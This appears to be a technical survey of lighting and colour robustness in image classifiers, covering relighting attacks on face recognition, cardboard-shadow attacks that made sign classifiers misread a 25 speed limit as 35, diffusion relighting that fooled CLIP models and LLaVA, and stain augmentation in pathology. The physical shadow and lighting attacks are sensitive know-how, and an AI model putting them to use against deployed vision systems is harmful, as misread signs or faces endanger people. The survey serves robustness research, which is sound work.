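| Training | Real lights | Search, radius 7.35 | Search, radius 8.81 | Search, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos under one fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
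| Photos under all lights | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Generator, random codes | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Generator, worst-case codes | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

The last two rows compare random and worst-case training with the same generator. On real photos, worst-case training scored 0.2 points higher, which is too small a difference to be evidence of a gain with 30 scenes. Training on ordinary photos taken under all the lights did better than either, probably because the generator's pictures are imperfect.

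The search did help under attack, where its lead over random codes grew from 3.9 points at the smallest radius to 10.7 at the largest. At the largest radius, however, the attack begins to cast dark shadows that hide the objects, so part of that lead comes from images where the materials are hard to make out.

Wong and Kolter found the same pattern with a generator trained on 12 of the CIFAR-10 corruptions. Classifiers trained with random codes and with worst-case codes had similar accuracy on those corruptions (90.5 and 90.3 percent) and on three corruptions left out of training (89.6 and 89.9 percent). Under a strong worst-case search, accuracy was 43.4 percent for the classifier trained with random codes and 55.6 percent for the one trained with worst-case codes.

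The results for the oranges and the scenes may differ because the tests differed in severity. Projector patterns are harsher and stranger than most room lighting, so they are probably closer to the worst case. Random draws of 147 weights also tend to average out to moderate light, and with only 100 renderings per epoch, a search would find extreme lighting far more often than random sampling. But the scenes are much closer to the images a deployed classifier would receive, and their results give no evidence that searching for the worst light improves average accuracy.

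Wong and Kolter also used randomized smoothing to obtain certificates. The smoothed model classified 30.7 percent of pixels correctly under real lights, fewer than a model trained under one fixed light. It had certified correct answers for 12.4 percent of pixels at a radius of 7.35. These certificates cover only lighting that the generator can produce, which does not include every light that could fall on the scene.

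### Relighting faces

Light can also be an attack on face recognition, which compares two photos and decides whether they show the same person. In *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) start from a finished photo instead of a 3D model. They estimate which way each part of the face points and how the original light fell on it, then multiply every pixel by a ratio:

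$$I' = I\cdot\frac{f(n, L')}{f(n, L)}$$

Here $f$ is the brightness that the cosine law predicts for a surface facing direction $n$, $L$ is the original light and $L'$ is the new one. Each light consists of the first nine spherical-harmonic weights. The skin's own color cancels out, so the attack doesn't require an estimate of it. If a cheek's shading is 0.8 under the original light and 0.4 under the new one, its linear intensity halves. The search takes ten gradient steps to make the relit face as different as possible from the original, as measured by a recognition network, while keeping each weight within a bound.

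The table shows results on photos of 1,000 celebrities. The score is the probability that the network rates two photos of the same person as more similar than two photos of different people, so guessing would score 0.5. Zhang and colleagues optimized the light against FaceNet and tested the same pictures on ArcFace, another recognition network.

| Bound on each weight | FaceNet, random light | FaceNet, adversarial | ArcFace, random light | ArcFace, adversarial |
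|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.940 | 0.917 |
| 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.895 | 0.926 | 0.839 |
| 0.8 | 0.951 | 0.725 | 0.877 | 0.730 |

Random lights up to a bound of 0.4 hardly affect FaceNet, but a light found by search within the same bound makes it fail on about one comparison in ten. Testing with random lights alone would miss this. The harmful light does almost as much damage to ArcFace, which was not used in the search, so either the two networks share the weakness or the light hides features that any network would need. At the larger bounds, light from below is especially harmful, and automatic image-quality scores fall noticeably.

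To try the attack physically, Zhang and colleagues mounted a bulb on a robotic arm and moved it until the light on a volunteer's face matched the computed light. The similarity between the volunteer's photo and a reference photo started at 0.71. The digital attack lowered it to 0.31, but the real bulb lowered it only to 0.59, a drop about 30 percent as large. A single bulb can't reproduce every combination of nine weights, and a test on one volunteer is weak evidence about other faces. Zhang and colleagues did not train a recognition network to withstand the attack.

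### Shadows on traffic signs

Shadow attacks need less equipment. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) cast a triangular shadow on a traffic sign. They searched for the corner positions (six coordinates) that minimized the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The search works by trial and error and needs only the classifier's confidence scores.

Inside the triangle, the simulation multiplies the Lab lightness channel by $k$ and leaves the color channels unchanged. Zhong and colleagues took the usual value of $k$, 0.43, from 400 photos with real shadows. At this value, a white surface keeps about 13 percent of its light. In the same photos, the blue-yellow channel also fell by about 10 percent on average, but the simulation does not include this change.

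With $k$ at 0.43, the attack succeeded on 98.2 percent of American signs and 90.5 percent of German ones. With weaker shadows ($k$ at 0.7), which leave a white surface with about 41 percent of its light, it succeeded on 72.7 percent of American signs and 66.7 percent of German ones. The search tried an average of 91 shadows per American sign before it succeeded, and 27 when the shadows were very dark. Harmful shadows are therefore probably not rare, and a pole or a branch might cast one by accident.

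The attack also worked with real shadows. Zhong and colleagues held up cardboard in sunlight to shade a 25 speed limit sign, then filmed the sign while moving closer. The classifier got all 220 frames wrong and read 96 percent of them as 35. In a dark stairwell lit by a flashlight, it got at least 95 percent of frames wrong for each of four signs. Both tests were small, and in the outdoor one the researchers marked the sign in each frame by hand, which a car would have to do itself. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extends the attack to Street View photos. The camera angle changes the sign's apparent shape, so the search needs a new outline of the sign for every photo.

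A fixed piece of cardboard casts a moving shadow as the sun crosses the sky. Zhong and colleagues simulated this for eight German traffic signs, aiming to fool the classifier at 8:30 in the morning. The classifier misread the signs for anywhere from dozens of seconds to several minutes. It read them correctly before and after, so an inspection at noon would find nothing wrong.

Searching for the worst-case shadow for every training image took too long, so the paper's defense adds one random shadow to each image per epoch. The paper presents this as a modified form of adversarial training, but it is random augmentation. It raised the share of signs that withstood the attack from 2 to 41 percent for American signs and from 10 to 26 percent for German ones, and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.1 points. On the American signs, the attacker also needed 850 tries per success instead of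 91.

It is unknown whether retraining the networks helps with ordinary shadows. Before the experiments, Zhong and colleagues removed photos in which the sign was dark or already in shadow, though those photos would have been a natural test.

### Lightness curves and real lamps

*ALA* uses a simpler method, optimizing one curve that maps each lightness value in a photo to a new one. This is a recoloring in the sense of the earlier sections, since pixels of equal lightness stay equal, and it could never give the two sides of the cardboard box different lightness values. But the curve can fall as well as rise, so it can make the lighter of two surfaces the darker one, as moving a lamp can. Allowing the curve to fall increased the attack's success rate against a ResNet50 from 84.3 to 94.2 percent. The final version, which also starts from a random curve and has safeguards for image quality,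 reached 97.5 percent.

The researchers then tried to recreate the attacked pictures with real lamps. They photographed an object, computed an attack with a simpler lightness curve, arranged the lights until the scene resembled the result and took a second photo. The classifier mislabeled the second photo for 80 percent of the 50 objects. Lamps cannot apply a lightness curve, so the match can only have been approximate. The study also did not test randomly arranged lamps, so the classifier might have mislabeled some of the objects under almost any unusual light.

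After fine-tuning on 6,000 attacked and 6,000 original photos, a ResNet50 also became more accurate on lightness changes that were not optimized to fool a network. Its accuracy on the lightness-corrupted images in ImageNet-C rose from 58.9 to 62.0 percent. But the study included no network fine-tuned on random lightness curves or on the original photos alone. Given Wong and Kolter's results, random curves might well have raised accuracy as much.

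### Relighting with diffusion models

Diffusion models can now relight an ordinary photo without a 3D model of the scene. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, used one called IC-Light to attack CLIP models, which match photos to written labels. The attacker controls three spots of light, each with a horizontal and a vertical position, a brightness and a radius:

$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - c_i\rVert^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

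Here $z$ is a point in the picture, $c_i$ the center of a spot, $I_i$ its brightness and $r_i$ its radius. IC-Light relights the photo using this pattern. The search can't use gradients, so it tests 20 patterns at a time for 200 rounds and moves toward those that work best. One penalty keeps the relit photo visually similar to the original, and another keeps the spots apart.

The table gives accuracy in percent on 300 photos of everyday objects. The shadow column gives accuracy on the same photos under the attack by Zhong and colleagues.

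| Model | Original | Shadow attack | Random relighting | Optimized relighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 84 | 71 | 46 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 82 | 81 | 64 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 79 | 67 | 51 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 84 |

Random relighting alone accounts for 36 to 62 percent of the loss, depending on the model. The largest model, EVA-CLIP, lost the least. Pictures made to fool the CLIP models also misled chatbots that use similar image encoders. LLaVA-1.6, for example, answered 64 percent of questions about the original photos correctly, 50 percent after random relighting and 43 percent after optimized relighting. These are older models, and current ones may do better.

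Lighting may not be the only cause of the errors, because a diffusion model redraws the whole picture and can also alter details of the object. GPT-4o rated how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale, and the averages were 3.65 for the originals, about 2.4 for the randomly relit photos and about 2.1 for the optimized ones. Running the photos through IC-Light with lighting close to the original would show how many errors the redrawing alone causes, but the study doesn't include this comparison or a test with real lamps. The spots of light have positions in the picture rather than in the room, so it isn't clear where the lamps would go.

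The study didn't train a model on relit photos, and no one seems to have published a test of worst-case training that uses a diffusion model to relight photos. The full search produces 4,000 relit versions of each photo, which is too many for a large training set. Relighting each photo once at random, before training, would be feasible and would already produce many harmful lighting conditions.

*Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) adds an objective to contrastive learning so that networks represent a photo's lighting as well as its content, instead of ignoring the lighting. Networks trained this way did consistently better than those trained for the same number of epochs with ordinary contrastive learning or lighting augmentation. The idea resembles Xiao and colleagues' color objective, and the method does not search for lighting that causes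 errors.

### From day to night

A classifier trained on daytime photos may have to work at night. One remedy is to give the network a quantity that stays the same when the light changes, such as the ratio of two neighboring intensities. If two patches of a flat wall have linear intensities of 0.4 and 0.2, halving the light gives 0.2 and 0.1, so the difference shrinks but the ratio is still 2. But on the cardboard box, where the two sides face different ways, moving the lamp changes the ratio from 1 to 3.7.

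*Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (2021) builds a physical model of how light reflects off surfaces into the first layer of a network. The layer turns a photo into a map of edges that, in theory, doesn't depend on the brightness or color of the light. The theory assumes matte, opaque materials and a single light that is the same everywhere in the scene. Few real scenes meet these conditions, but the networks still benefited, even though the layer also removes useful color information.

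Lighting changes can also be learned, but the traffic-sign network described earlier turned dark photos into bright ones, which is the easier direction because bright photos contain more detail. No published study seems to have trained a classifier on worst-case lighting and then tested it on photos taken at night.

### What a search for the worst light leaves out

Photos taken in low light have more noise relative to their brightness than photos taken in bright light. Light arrives at a sensor as separate photons, and their number varies randomly by about the square root of the average. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1 percent. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 100 and varies by about 10, or 10 percent, and brightening the photo afterwards brightens the noise as well. An attack that darkens a finished daytime photo keeps the noise at 1 percent, so the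 result is far less noisy than a real night photo. Training for real night photos would have to cover noise and low contrast together, but Kireev and colleagues found that training with noise made networks worse on low-contrast images.

Very bright areas cause the opposite problem. Suppose two parts of a white shirt reflect linear intensities of 1.2 and 2.0, but the camera clips both to 1 and stores 255. An attack that halves the light in the finished photo gives both parts a value of 188. A real photo taken in half the light would have 203 in the first part and 255 in the second, so the folds of the shirt would be visible. Some attacks deliberately avoid extreme exposure. ALA keeps every pixel within the original photo's range of lightness, and Liu, Tao and colleagues stopped their search after 30 steps partly to keep it from turning the lights off. These limits keep the pictures recognizable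 but exclude the underexposed and overexposed photos that cameras take.

Most scenes also have more than one light. Zhong and colleagues point out that the shadow attack needs a single strong source. With two equal lamps, blocking one halves the light on a white sign, which corresponds to a $k$ of 0.76, a weaker shadow than any they tested. When the lamps have different colors, as with a window and a desk lamp, each side of an object takes on a different tint, and every shadow has the color of the lamp that still reaches it. A nine-weight light with separate weights for each color channel can reproduce the tints but not the shadows. The shadow attack darkens part of the picture without changing its color, so it can't reproduce the tints.

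## A worked case: stain color in tissue and cell images

Microscope slides avoid most of the complications of lamps and shadows because a scanner shines a steady light through a very thin slice of tissue. The color of a slide therefore depends mainly on the tissue, the dyes and the scanner, but the same kind of tissue can still look quite different from one hospital to the next. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in a collection of lymph-node images from Dutch hospitals, the tiles from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Radboud.

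Researchers have measured color differences more thoroughly in stained tissue images than in most other kinds of photo. One public collection, PLISM, shows neighboring slices of the same 46 types of human tissue under 13 staining protocols and seven scanners, with all 91 images aligned. Pathology is also one of the few fields in which a large system trained with worst-case color changes has gone into service at many hospitals.

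### From dye to pixel value

Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so labs dye it, most commonly with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin turns the rest of the cell, as well as muscle and connective tissue, shades of pink.

Each layer of dye absorbs a fixed fraction of the light that reaches it. If one layer lets through half of the green light, two layers let through a quarter. This is the Beer-Lambert law, which for two dyes and color channel $k$ gives

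$$I_k = I_{0,k}\cdot 10^{-(h\,H_k + e\,E_k)}, \qquad D_k = -\log_{10}\frac{I_k}{I_{0,k}} = h\,H_k + e\,E_k$$

Here $I_{0,k}$ is the light that passes through empty glass in channel $k$, $I_k$ is the light that passes through the tissue, and $D_k$ is the optical density. The amounts of hematoxylin and eosin are $h$ and $e$, and $H_k$ and $E_k$ describe how strongly each dye absorbs light in that channel. Because the two dyes' densities add, software can calculate both amounts from a pixel's three densities, a step called color deconvolution.

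Random stain augmentation multiplies the amount of each stain by a random factor, adds a random shift, and converts the result back to RGB. For example, a pixel in a nucleus might have a hematoxylin amount of $h = 0.40$ and an eosin amount of $e = 0.20$. Common values for absorption in red, green and blue are (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) for hematoxylin and (0.07, 0.99, 0.11) for eosin, so the pixel's densities are 0.274, 0.478 and 0.138.

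| Step | Hematoxylin | Eosin | Nucleus (RGB) | Empty glass (RGB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.20 | (136, 85, 186) | (255, 255, 255) |
| Multiply by 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.16 | (121, 82, 178) | (255, 255, 255) |
| Add 0.02 hematoxylin | 0.50 | 0.16 | (118, 79, 175) | (247, 247, 252) |

Multiplying the stain density is like leaving the slide in the dye longer or cutting a thicker slice, and it leaves empty glass white. Adding to the density tints the glass as well, as leftover dye would. A scanner lamp of a slightly different color has a similar effect, because it adds a constant to the density in each channel.

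The example uses stored pixel values instead of linear intensities, as stain software usually does. If the stored values follow a pure power curve, using them divides every density by the same number, so the densities still add up. Other color processing in the scanner can make this untrue.

The nucleus's color shifted by up to 18 steps, more than twice the usual pixel-norm bound but within the 25 or so that the RGB version of ReColorAdv allows. This kind of augmentation is also a smooth function of color, so pixels of equal color stay equal. Real differences between laboratories need not follow such a function, because two structures that look the same under one protocol may take up dye differently under another.

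### Random changes across nine laboratories

In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019), Tellez, Litjens and colleagues compared random augmentation with stain normalization, which recolors every image to match a template. They trained 760 small networks on images from a single hospital and tested them on nine sets of images with different staining, nearly all from other laboratories. The tasks were finding dividing cells, finding tumor in lymph nodes, recognizing a type of prostate tissue, and distinguishing up to nine kinds of colorectal tissue.

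The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over the nine test sets. For a two-class task, the AUC is the probability that the network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The "deconvolution" method normalizes the estimated stain amounts, and the "neural network" method uses a network trained to undo artificial color changes.

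| Augmentation in training | No normalization | Grayscale | Deconvolution | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and mirroring only | 0.672 | 0.863 | 0.867 | 0.918 |
| Plus blur, noise, brightness, contrast | 0.716 | 0.939 | 0.872 | 0.933 |
| Plus any hue and saturation | 0.947 | – | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| Plus slightly changed stain amounts | 0.949 | – | 0.915 | 0.946 |

Random color changes raised the average AUC from 0.716 to about 0.95, and adding normalization did not raise it further. The improvement was largest on the purple Utrecht slides. A network trained with brightness and contrast changes but no color changes had an AUC of 0.177 on those slides, which means it usually gave healthy tissue a higher tumor score than tumor tissue. A network trained with changed stain amounts had an AUC of 0.968. On images from the training hospital, heavy augmentation lowered performance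 by less than 1 percent on average.

Whether the colors were realistic hardly mattered. Shifting hue through the full color circle produces unrealistic green and yellow tissue, but it worked about as well as small changes to the stain amounts. Afifi and Brown's RGB jitter, which is also unrealistic, did similarly well against white-balance errors.

Normalization also takes computing time after training. *Stain Consistency Learning* (2023) points out that a hospital must normalize every new image, whereas augmentation is needed only during training. The four methods that Tellez and colleagues timed took between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours to normalize a large slide.

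*RandStainNA* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches by normalizing each training image to a different random template. A template is a mean and a standard deviation for each of three color channels, drawn from distributions fitted to real slides. The method shifts and rescales each of the image's channels to match the template, much as Natural Color Fool matches a photo to its target colors.

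Shen and colleagues trained six kinds of network to recognize eight types of colorectal tissue and tested them on a separate set of 7,180 images. Average accuracy was 76.7 percent with no color treatment, 91.8 percent with the best fixed template and 94.0 percent with random templates. With ordinary random augmentation, accuracy ranged from 78.7 to 91.8 percent, depending on the color space and the strength of the changes. Choosing the range well therefore mattered more here than in the experiments by Tellez and colleagues. Using only ten images per tissue type to find the range gave 93.4 percent, compared with 94.0 percent using the whole training set.

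### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Most recent work in pathology starts from a foundation model, a large network that learns from huge numbers of unlabeled slides to turn each image tile into a list of numbers. A small classifier then learns the medical task from those numbers. Training on so many slides does not necessarily make the foundation model ignore staining. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that all ten models it examined strongly encode which hospital an image came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) recounts that, for all but one of those models, a simple classifier could identify the hospital with 93 to 99 percent accuracy.

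A hospital's signature does harm when a model uses it as a shortcut for diagnosis. *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, from analytica-world, describes a model that called a clearly malignant sample healthy because the sample came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy ones.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, built a benchmark, PathoROB, around this problem. It looks at the tiles that a model places closest to a given tile and computes

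$$\text{robustness index} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

where $SO$ counts neighbors of the same tissue class from another hospital and $OS$ counts neighbors of another class from the same hospital. If 80 neighbors share only the class and 20 share only the hospital, the index is 0.8. Twenty models scored between 0.46 and 0.88. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, but stain normalization combined with a statistical correction of the models' outputs didn't remove the loss of accuracy between hospitals.

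The scanner's share of that loss seems to depend on the task. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) tests a classifier that recognizes how a laboratory preserved the tissue. The classifier was 89 percent accurate at its home hospital but 56 and 50 percent accurate at two hospitals with other brands of scanner. Those hospitals also prepared their own slides, so the scanner may not be the only cause of the drop. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) avoids this problem by using three scanners to digitize the same slides. The cancer grades from three models agreed closely across scanners, with average scores between 0.91 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

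Fine-tuning on real pairs of images removes much of the hospital signature. SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), uses the aligned PLISM images. The model is given a spot of tissue under one stain and scanner and must find the same spot among 900 tiles that all share another stain and scanner. It can't use color to find the match, because every candidate has the same staining.

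SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven models tested, from 0.47 to 0.84 for the weakest and from 0.86 to 0.91 for the strongest. These gains may be slightly overstated, since the researchers used the same benchmark to decide when to stop training. In a second test, the models had to find matching spots under stains or scanners left out of training. Fine-tuning raised their success rates from 75–98 percent to at least 99 percent across scanners, and from 56–83 percent to 88–93 percent across stains. Stain looks like the harder problem, but some of the difference may arise because different stains required different slices of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells.

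Another fine-tuning method, described in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. SPECTRA relies on measured variation instead of searching for harmful colors. Such measurements are available in pathology but rarely for everyday photos.

### Worst-case color in cervical screening

*Large-scale cervical precancerous screening via AI-assisted cytology whole slide image analysis* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did use a worst-case search. Its system, STRIDE, examines cervical smears for cells that may turn into cancer. Smears contain loose cells (cytology), whereas the work above concerns intact tissue (histology). Laboratories also usually stain smears with a different mixture of dyes, so results may not carry over between the two fields.

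A smear contains about 80,000 cells. STRIDE first picks out the most suspicious ones, and a second network uses them to judge the whole slide. The color training comes at the end, as a final round of fine-tuning, and follows this objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert r\rVert < \rho}\; L(X + r,\, Y;\, \theta) + L(X,\, Y;\, \theta), \qquad r \approx \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

Here $X$ is a slide, $Y$ its diagnosis and $r$ a list of just three numbers, one for each color channel. Training runs as follows:

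1. Compute $g$, the slope of the loss with respect to the three offsets.
2. Take one step of length $\rho = 0.1$ in that direction.
3. Add the resulting offsets to every pixel of the slide.
4. Update the network using both the shifted slide and the original.

The method does this in both RGB and HSV, to vary the colors more. If the slope in RGB is (0.3, −0.4, 0), the offsets are (0.06, −0.08, 0), so every pixel gains 15 steps of red and loses 20 of green. No channel can move by more than about 25 steps. In HSV, an offset of 0.1 can shift the hue by up to 36 degrees.

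A single-step search needs only roughly one extra forward and backward pass, but it is about the weakest gradient search possible. It always goes to the edge of the permitted range, in whichever direction looks worst from the starting point, and misses any failure elsewhere.

The RGB offset also imitates staining poorly. In the worked example, extra hematoxylin and less eosin darkened the red channel of the nucleus by 15 steps and left the glass white. An RGB offset that darkened the nucleus this way would darken the glass just as much. Like a change in staining, though, the offset changes all the cells on a slide together.

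Li and colleagues tested STRIDE on 3,061 slides from ten hospitals whose data had not been used to train it. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of abnormal slides, they measured specificity, the share of normal slides classified as normal. STRIDE's specificity averaged 67 percent, compared with 35 percent for an earlier kind of system that trains the cell network and the slide network separately. This would reduce false alarms from 650 to 330 per thousand healthy women.

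Li and colleagues attribute most of this gain, about 25 points, to training the two networks together on more varied data, not to color changes. If those are percentage points, they account for a rise from 35 to 60 percent, which leaves about 7 points for color adversarial training and random stain augmentation combined. The search itself could have contributed anywhere from none to all of those 7 points.

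After deployment, STRIDE processed more than 233,000 slides from 105 centers, mostly small-town hospitals. Without further adjustment, it caught 98.5 percent of abnormal slides and cleared 62 percent of normal ones. Few classifiers with worst-case color training have had a real-world test this large. But the deployment didn't include a version without the color training for comparison, so the result is evidence that the whole system works at new hospitals but doesn't show whether the search for worst-case colors helped.

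The missing control would be easy to run: repeat the final fine-tuning with three random offsets of the same length, then compare specificity at the ten unseen hospitals. Because there are only three numbers to choose, random draws would probably find many of the harmful colors, as they did with the two-number color-shift attack.

### What global shifts leave out

Springenberg, Frommholz and colleagues (2022), in *From Modern CNNs to Vision Transformers*, trained eleven kinds of network to recognize breast cancer, with random hue shifts around the whole color circle. The networks performed well under global color changes. Springenberg and colleagues then tried a more realistic kind of recoloring, training an image-to-image network to give pictures from one of two public datasets, IDC and BreaKHis, the coloring of the other. Unlike a hue shift, this recoloring can change a nucleus differently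 from the tissue around it.

The table gives AUC averaged over the eleven networks. In the last column, the foreign images have the coloring of the training data.

| Trained on | Same dataset | Same dataset, recolored | Other dataset | Other dataset, recolored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 0.946 | 0.915 | 0.653 | 0.692 |
| BreaKHis | 0.969 | 0.851 | 0.650 | 0.587 |

Recoloring alone lowered the AUC by 0.03 for networks trained on IDC and by 0.12 for those trained on BreaKHis, so training on every possible hue shift was not enough to handle these colors. Springenberg and colleagues conclude that global color changes don't make networks robust to realistic stain changes. That goes further than their evidence, because they tested no networks trained without hue shifts, whose AUC might have fallen more.

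The recoloring network may also have caused some of the damage. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing prevents it from giving cancerous tissue the colors of healthy tissue.

Color explains only part of the loss between datasets. Recoloring images from the other dataset to match the training images raised AUC by just 0.04 in one direction and lowered it further in the other. The remaining loss must come from differences such as sharpness, tissue preparation or patient selection, or from recoloring too inaccurate to help.

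Tellez and colleagues' networks did very well at other hospitals after training on all hues, which seems to contradict these results, but those networks also trained on random changes in saturation, brightness, contrast, blur and noise. When a laboratory changes its protocol, one dye can become stronger and the other weaker, and a hue shift alone can't reproduce that.

Researchers could use PLISM to measure how much of the real variation is global. Its scanner pairs show the same slice of tissue, so they could fit the best single color-mapping function for each pair and measure the remaining color difference. No one seems to have compared a network trained on random stain amounts with one trained on the worst amounts within the same bounds, and researchers could do this by testing both on all 91 of PLISM's combinations.

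### Hiding the hospital from the network

Domain-adversarial training sounds similar to adversarial color training but changes no images. It adds a second classifier that tries to name the laboratory from the network's internal features, and trains the network to make that classifier fail:

$$\min_{f,\,c}\;\max_{d}\;\; L_{\text{task}}\big(c(f(x)),\,y\big) - \lambda\, L_{\text{lab}}\big(d(f(x)),\,s\big)$$

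Here $f$ computes the features of image $x$, $c$ predicts the diagnosis $y$, and $d$ predicts the laboratory $s$. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to hiding the laboratory. The adversary is the classifier $d$, whereas in adversarial color training it is the search for a harmful recoloring.

This method can remove differences that no color formula describes, such as sharpness or compression. But it needs images labeled by laboratory and learns only about the laboratories in the training data. Lafarge, Pluim and colleagues (2017), in *Domain-adversarial neural networks to address the appearance variability of histopathology images*, recommend combining it with color augmentation for detecting dividing cells in breast tissue. *Improving Stain Invariance of CNNs for Segmentation by Fusing Channel Attention* (2023) replaces the laboratory label with the colors of the two stains, which software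 can estimate from the image. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, applies an adversarial method of this kind to foundation models.

Training a classifier to ignore which hospital a slide came from can also make it ignore signs of disease. Suppose 90 percent of the slides from one hospital show cancer and 10 percent of those from another do. A feature that detects cancer perfectly then also identifies the hospital 90 percent of the time, so the training penalizes it. Hospital and diagnosis are also linked in The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public collections of slides, where each site code stands for one hospital and one type of cancer. A recoloring attack avoids this problem because it never uses the name of the hospital.

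### Pixel-norm attacks on pathology models

Several studies of adversarial attacks in pathology look at small, independent changes to each pixel. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) trained a network to find tumor cells in H&E images of breast tissue, with 89 percent accuracy. Their attack succeeded every time, even when it could change each pixel value by at most half a step, the smallest change that survives rounding. They also computed one fixed pattern that hid the tumor from the network in 319 of 376 new images. A pathologist viewed 20 attacked images on two occasions and recognized the tumor in 18 of them each time, about as often as in the originals.

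Foote and colleagues suggest using such attacks as a routine test, because compression, rescanning and staining also alter pixel values slightly. The comparison is loose, because those changes aren't aimed at the network's weak points, and staining shifts colors over large areas by much more than half a step.

Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, trained a network against pixel changes of up to 8/255 in microscope images of brain tumors. Accuracy on attacked image patches rose from 5.5 to 57.2 percent, while accuracy on unchanged patches fell from 83.1 to 66.4 percent. The microscope needs no dye, so the experiment does not test stain changes. A loss of 17 points on ordinary images would be hard to justify for a hospital that worries about staining and not about attackers, especially as Tellez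 and colleagues lost almost no accuracy by training with random stain changes.

### When the stain is the diagnosis

Color matters little for some tasks in pathology. In experiments by Tellez and colleagues, networks that saw only grayscale images, and were trained with random brightness and contrast changes, reached an average AUC of 0.939, only 0.010 below the best networks with color. The gap was widest on one set of prostate images, at 0.028. On one set of lymph-node images, the grayscale network scored slightly higher.

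Other diagnoses depend on how much dye a cell takes up. Cancer cells often have unusually dark nuclei, a feature called hyperchromasia. Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) list it in *MorphGen* among the signs pathologists rely on, and warn that strong color augmentation can distort such features.

Suppose a normal nucleus takes up 0.4 units of hematoxylin and a hyperchromatic one takes up 0.6. An attacker who may scale the stain by 20 percent in either direction can bring both to 0.48, by raising the first and lowering the second. If the network sees one nucleus at a time and darkness is the only cue available, this creates the label conflict described earlier, which no training can resolve.

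A network can avoid the conflict if its input includes the neighboring cells. Scaling the stain across the whole slide leaves the abnormal nucleus 1.5 times as dense as the normal one, so the network can compare the two. A trainer should therefore apply one change to the whole slide, as Li and colleagues do, rather than a separate change to each cell. Scaling is also safer than adding, because adding 0.2 units everywhere would reduce the ratio from 1.5 to 1.33.

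Training a network to ignore color is riskiest with stains that mark a particular protein, often with a brown dye called DAB. Doctors can choose a patient's treatment based on the amount of brown, so a network that ignores it is useless for that decision. Laboratories often place a piece of control tissue with a known amount of the protein on the same slide. If the network's input includes the control, it can use it as a reference for how strong the staining is.
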